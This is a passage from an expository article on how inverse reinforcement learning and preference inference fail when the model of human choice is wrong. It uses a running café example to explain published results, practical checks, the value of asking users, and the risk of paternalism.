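More data of the same kind won't fix this. Steinhardt compares the problem to fitting a straight line to a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5. Unlimited data from the first range would make the modeller certain of a slope that is badly wrong in the second.

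### Which errors are harmless

Some wrong assumptions don't affect the conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows the user's complete policy but assumes the wrong choice rule. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred objective has the same best policies as the true one. Their stricter standard requires the two objectives to rank all policies in the same order.

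| Assumed choice rule | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q values | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong beta |
| Soft Bellman equation | No simple description | A wrong beta |

Suppose three cafés are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the worker, who goes to the best one 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1 will infer that the best café is worth ln 8, or about 2.1, more than each of the other two, and that those two are equally good. The observer identifies the favourite correctly, so this error is harmless by the weaker standard. But if the favourite closes, the observer has no basis for choosing which of the other two to suggest.

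A wrong beta is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the objective, but with just ten lunches it would still distort the observer's confidence. The result also assumes that the true beta is the same in every situation, but it wasn't for the people comparing phone contracts.

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. This is a problem because modellers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

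### How large the error can be

An objective that isn't exactly right might still be close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Two objectives picked at random are almost always about 0.5 apart. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to an inferred objective at least 0.5 from the true one.

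The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose the worker prefers the near café by 1 and has a discount factor of 0.9 per lunch, but the observer assumes 0.91. A second objective adds 910 to the reward for every far lunch and subtracts 1,000 from the reward at the lunch after it. Under the observer's assumption, this objective fits the worker's choices as well as the original, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 and the two changes cancel. With the true factor of 0.9, the later loss counts for only 900, so each far lunch gains 10 and the far café is better by 9 under the new objective.

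Nobody has such an objective, and an observer who only considered rewards that depend on today's café would never infer it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates in this way may avoid some of their results, provided the candidates still include the true objective. They also use a worst-case standard, under which one bad example makes a model fail, so the theorems don't show how often a real observer would go this badly wrong.

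Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first prove a worst case of their own, in which actions are continuous, such as the speed of a car, and a user's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation yet still lead to a very large error. But the proof relies on a strange user who is far more likely to drive at exactly the recorded speeds than at speeds almost identical to them.

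They then rule out such users by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, by at least some amount c, as the parameters of the objective change. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

The divergence here is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the worker prefers the near café by 1, so under the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1 they go there 73% of the time. A mild habit multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which raises this to 80%. The divergence is then 0.013. If the gap could be anything from −2 to 2, c is about 0.077, and the squared error can't exceed about 0.33. With a long record, the observer would infer a gap of 1.39 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.15.

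The formula compares the true and assumed probabilities at the user's true objective, which the observer doesn't know. For the worker who prefers the far café by 1 but usually thinks it is closed, the Boltzmann rule with the true objective predicts lunch at the near café on 27% of days, but the worker eats there on 85%. The divergence is large, but the observer won't notice it, because a gap of 1.77 in favour of the near café fits the record perfectly. This worker also violates the assumption about curvature.

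Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated users who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control, or still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them as a group. Their estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

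That is encouraging, but the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, a single number. Each step also moved the model straight towards the right answer, whereas a modeller who adds a plausible bias may move away from it. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared distance. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any preference, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but imply opposite preferences.

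### Why a user's limits can be informative

With a correct model of a user's limits, the user's choices can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational user's choices would. For example, customers' occasional errors could show a shop how much they value a product.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with other limits. In one simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed more about what they wanted.

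The researchers scored each inference by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the true objective. With four possible objectives, guessing scores 1.39. The observer scored 1.38 for the driver who planned seven steps ahead, 0.82 for five and 0.69 for three. The researchers also compared eight biases with perfect rationality in small random decision problems, and all but one were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

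But the observer in these comparisons knew exactly which bias the user had. When Chan and colleagues assumed the Boltzmann rule for biased users, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Using the café record can also be worse than ignoring it. An observer who assumes the worker is informed gives "likes far" a probability of 1 in 404. If "likes far" is true, the log loss is 6.0, compared with 0.69 for giving it a probability of 1 in 2.

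An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength worked better than assuming the Boltzmann rule. So a modeller should probably work out whether the user is forgetful, misinformed or short-sighted before trying to measure how strong that bias is.

### Five checks, in order

A sensible first check is to simulate users with known objectives and see whether the method recovers them. Chan and colleagues used simulations for this reason, since nobody can look up a real person's true objective. Failure can take several forms:

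- The posterior stays at the prior however long the record is, as it would for the informed and misinformed workers who both had near lunches 73% of the time.
- The method is too sure of itself. If its 90% intervals contain the true gap for only 60 of 100 simulated users, they are too narrow.
- The estimates are extreme. About 4% of simulated workers with a gap of 1 will have ten near lunches in a row, and the best-fitting gap for them is infinite.

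The modeller should then simulate users who break the assumptions as well.

The next step is to compare the model's predictions with the real record, looking at patterns as well as totals. In the roadworks example, a constant 80% chance of a near lunch matches the total of eight, but it doesn't explain why both far lunches fell on the only two days when the direct street was open. If lunches didn't depend on the roadworks, the chance of the two far lunches falling on those two days would be 1 in 45.

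The third check is to write down a prediction of how the user will respond to a change before it happens. Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred value by whether it predicts well in many different settings. Suppose the observer tells the worker that the far café is open. If the worker already knew this and prefers the near café by 1, the chance of three or fewer near lunches in the next ten days is about 0.5%, so that result would be strong evidence against the model. The change should resemble the intended use. For example, someone building an assistant that orders lunch in advance should test the model on lunches the worker orders in advance.

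The modeller should also repeat the inference with different boundaries and limits. A change in the preferred café matters, though a change in the size of the gap may not. In the habit example, raising the assumed share of automatic trips from 60% to 70% changed the inference from indifference to a preference for the far café. Given Skalse and Abate's results, the modeller should vary the discount factor and the transition probabilities too.

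Asking the user comes last because it takes up their time and because the earlier checks show what to ask. If the inference depends on whether the worker thinks the far café is closed, "Did you know it's open at lunchtime?" is a better question than "Which café do you prefer?" If the worker replies "I thought it had shut down", the modeller has to change the model and redo the inference. Adding the reply to the old model as evidence isn't enough, because the eight lunches at the near café could outweigh it. Interpreting the reply also requires a normative assumption about when people's statements are reliable.

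### When a question is worth asking

An overconfident assistant can wrongly conclude that a useful question isn't worth asking. Suppose it has to choose a worker's default café for one lunch. The worker prefers one of the cafés by 1 unit of utility, so the wrong default lowers their utility by 1, and the annoyance of answering a question lowers it by 0.1.

If the model assumes the worker is informed, the ten lunches give odds of 403 to 1 in favour of "likes near". The probability that the near café is the wrong default is then 1/404, so the expected loss from using it is about 0.0025. The loss from asking a question would be 40 times as large.

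Suppose the assistant also considers the possibility that the worker likes the far café but usually thinks it is closed. That explanation fits the lunches about as well, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02 to 1 in its favour. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, either default has an expected loss of about 0.5. Asking a question that settles the matter has a loss of only 0.1, so it reduces the expected loss by about 0.4. Even if the worker's answer were right only 90% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.2, with 0.1 from asking and 0.1 from the chance of a wrong answer.

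For a single lunch, the false belief's prior probability only has to be above about 10% for asking to be worthwhile. If the assistant initially thinks the informed explanation is 20 times as likely as the false belief, the expected loss without asking is about 0.05 per lunch, so it is worth asking if the default will last for at least three lunches. Even under the overconfident model, it would be worth asking if the default lasted for 41.

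These calculations need a probability for each explanation. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule for cases where the modeller knows only which objectives fit the data. For each possible action, find the objective under which it does worst, then take the action whose worst result is least bad:

best action = the action that minimises max over fitting objectives of loss(objective, action)

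Suppose the record is consistent with any gap from 2 in favour of the near café to 0.5 in favour of the far one. Always booking the near café could leave the worker worse off by up to 0.5 per lunch, and always booking the far one by up to 2. Booking the near café on four days out of five keeps the average loss to at most 0.4 per lunch, the lowest limit the assistant can guarantee. If that loss is still too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if there is none to collect, accepting a weaker guarantee.

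This rule gives a far-fetched objective as much influence as a likely one, so it can be very cautious. It also offers no protection if the true objective isn't among those that fit. If the worker thought the far café was closed but the assistant assumed the worker was informed, the assistant would, after enough lunches, rule out the worker's true preference and have no reason to ask.

### Impulses mistaken for preferences

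Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen. It always reorders the milk. The owner can't resist Doritos and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records how quickly the bags run out and orders bigger ones, then more of them, until the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

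The small bags were a constraint the owner had chosen, but the pantry treated them as a shortage and removed them. This also removed the best evidence of what the owner wanted. The pantry's predictions could still be excellent, because the owner eats whatever Doritos are there.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, a problem whose goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander knows only when echoes return, so working out what is outside requires a theory of how sound travels through water. Likewise, a modeller needs a theory of how wants lead to behaviour.

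The problem also arises when programs learn from experts' decisions. A program trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what a radiologist will say about an X-ray, including what they say when tired. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working, so they can't correct for fatigue.

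Kleinberg and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook's news feed. For white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower, and the reverse was true for Black users. They argue that people often act on automatic biases they would reject on reflection, and that an algorithm trained on their clicks can learn these biases. The ranking alone doesn't show which users would reject it.

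### Poverty mistaken for taste

Lack of money can look like a preference for cheap things. Suppose lunch costs £4 at the near café and £7 at the far one, and a worker can spend £5. They will go to the near café every day, however much they prefer the far one. A recommender that ignores the budget will infer that they prefer the near café and stop showing them places like the far one. It may keep doing so after a pay rise, so they may never see the places they can now afford.

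A model that includes prices can still favour people with more money if the modeller uses pounds to measure how much people want something. Imagine two workers who would each get 1 more unit of value from the far café. A pound is worth 0.5 units to the first, who has little money, and 0.1 units to the second. The first would pay up to £2 extra to eat there, and the second up to £10. A system that gave the last table to whoever would pay more would always choose the second worker, although both want it equally.

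### Real wishes dismissed as mistakes

The opposite danger is explaining away something the user really wants. For example, an assistant might book the near café every day for a worker who went to the far one because they craved soup.

This error is hard to correct from behaviour alone. If the model assumes that slips are equally common whatever the worker wants, each lunch at the far café has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the posterior over what they want unchanged. Even if the worker went there every day for months, the assistant would conclude only that they were becoming more careless. A modeller should therefore decide in advance what evidence would show that a supposed mistake reflects what the worker wants.

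### Judging welfare without a hidden objective

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to judge people's welfare from their choices without assuming a hidden objective. They describe each choice by the options available and by what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of day or which option is the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

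By this standard, neither café in the record ranks above the other, because the worker chose each at least once. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst leave out choices a person made while misunderstanding the options. If the worker thought the far café was closed on each of the eight days they went to the near one, only the two lunches at the far café remain, and the far café ranks higher.

The method makes conflicts between choices explicit, but someone still has to decide which choices to leave out. The pantry's owner buys small bags of Doritos in the shop and empties large ones at home. Counting only the choices made in the shop supports ordering small bags, while counting only those made at home supports ordering large ones. If both count, the choices don't determine how many Doritos the pantry should order.

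The main objection to correcting people's mistakes is that it is paternalistic. An analyst who treats snacking as a mistake and shopping as evidence of what people want may be imposing their own view of how people should eat. Some people, after thinking it over, would rather have the Doritos. The objection is weaker for false beliefs, since an assistant can tell the worker that the far café is open and leave the choice to them. It is much stronger when the system acts on the supposed mistake without telling the user.

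The pantry has to order some number of bags, so it can't avoid the issue by doing nothing. It could ask the owner each Sunday how many they want for the week and stick to that number. This still favours what the owner wants when planning over what they want when snacking, but the owner had already chosen this arrangement and can change it the following Sunday.
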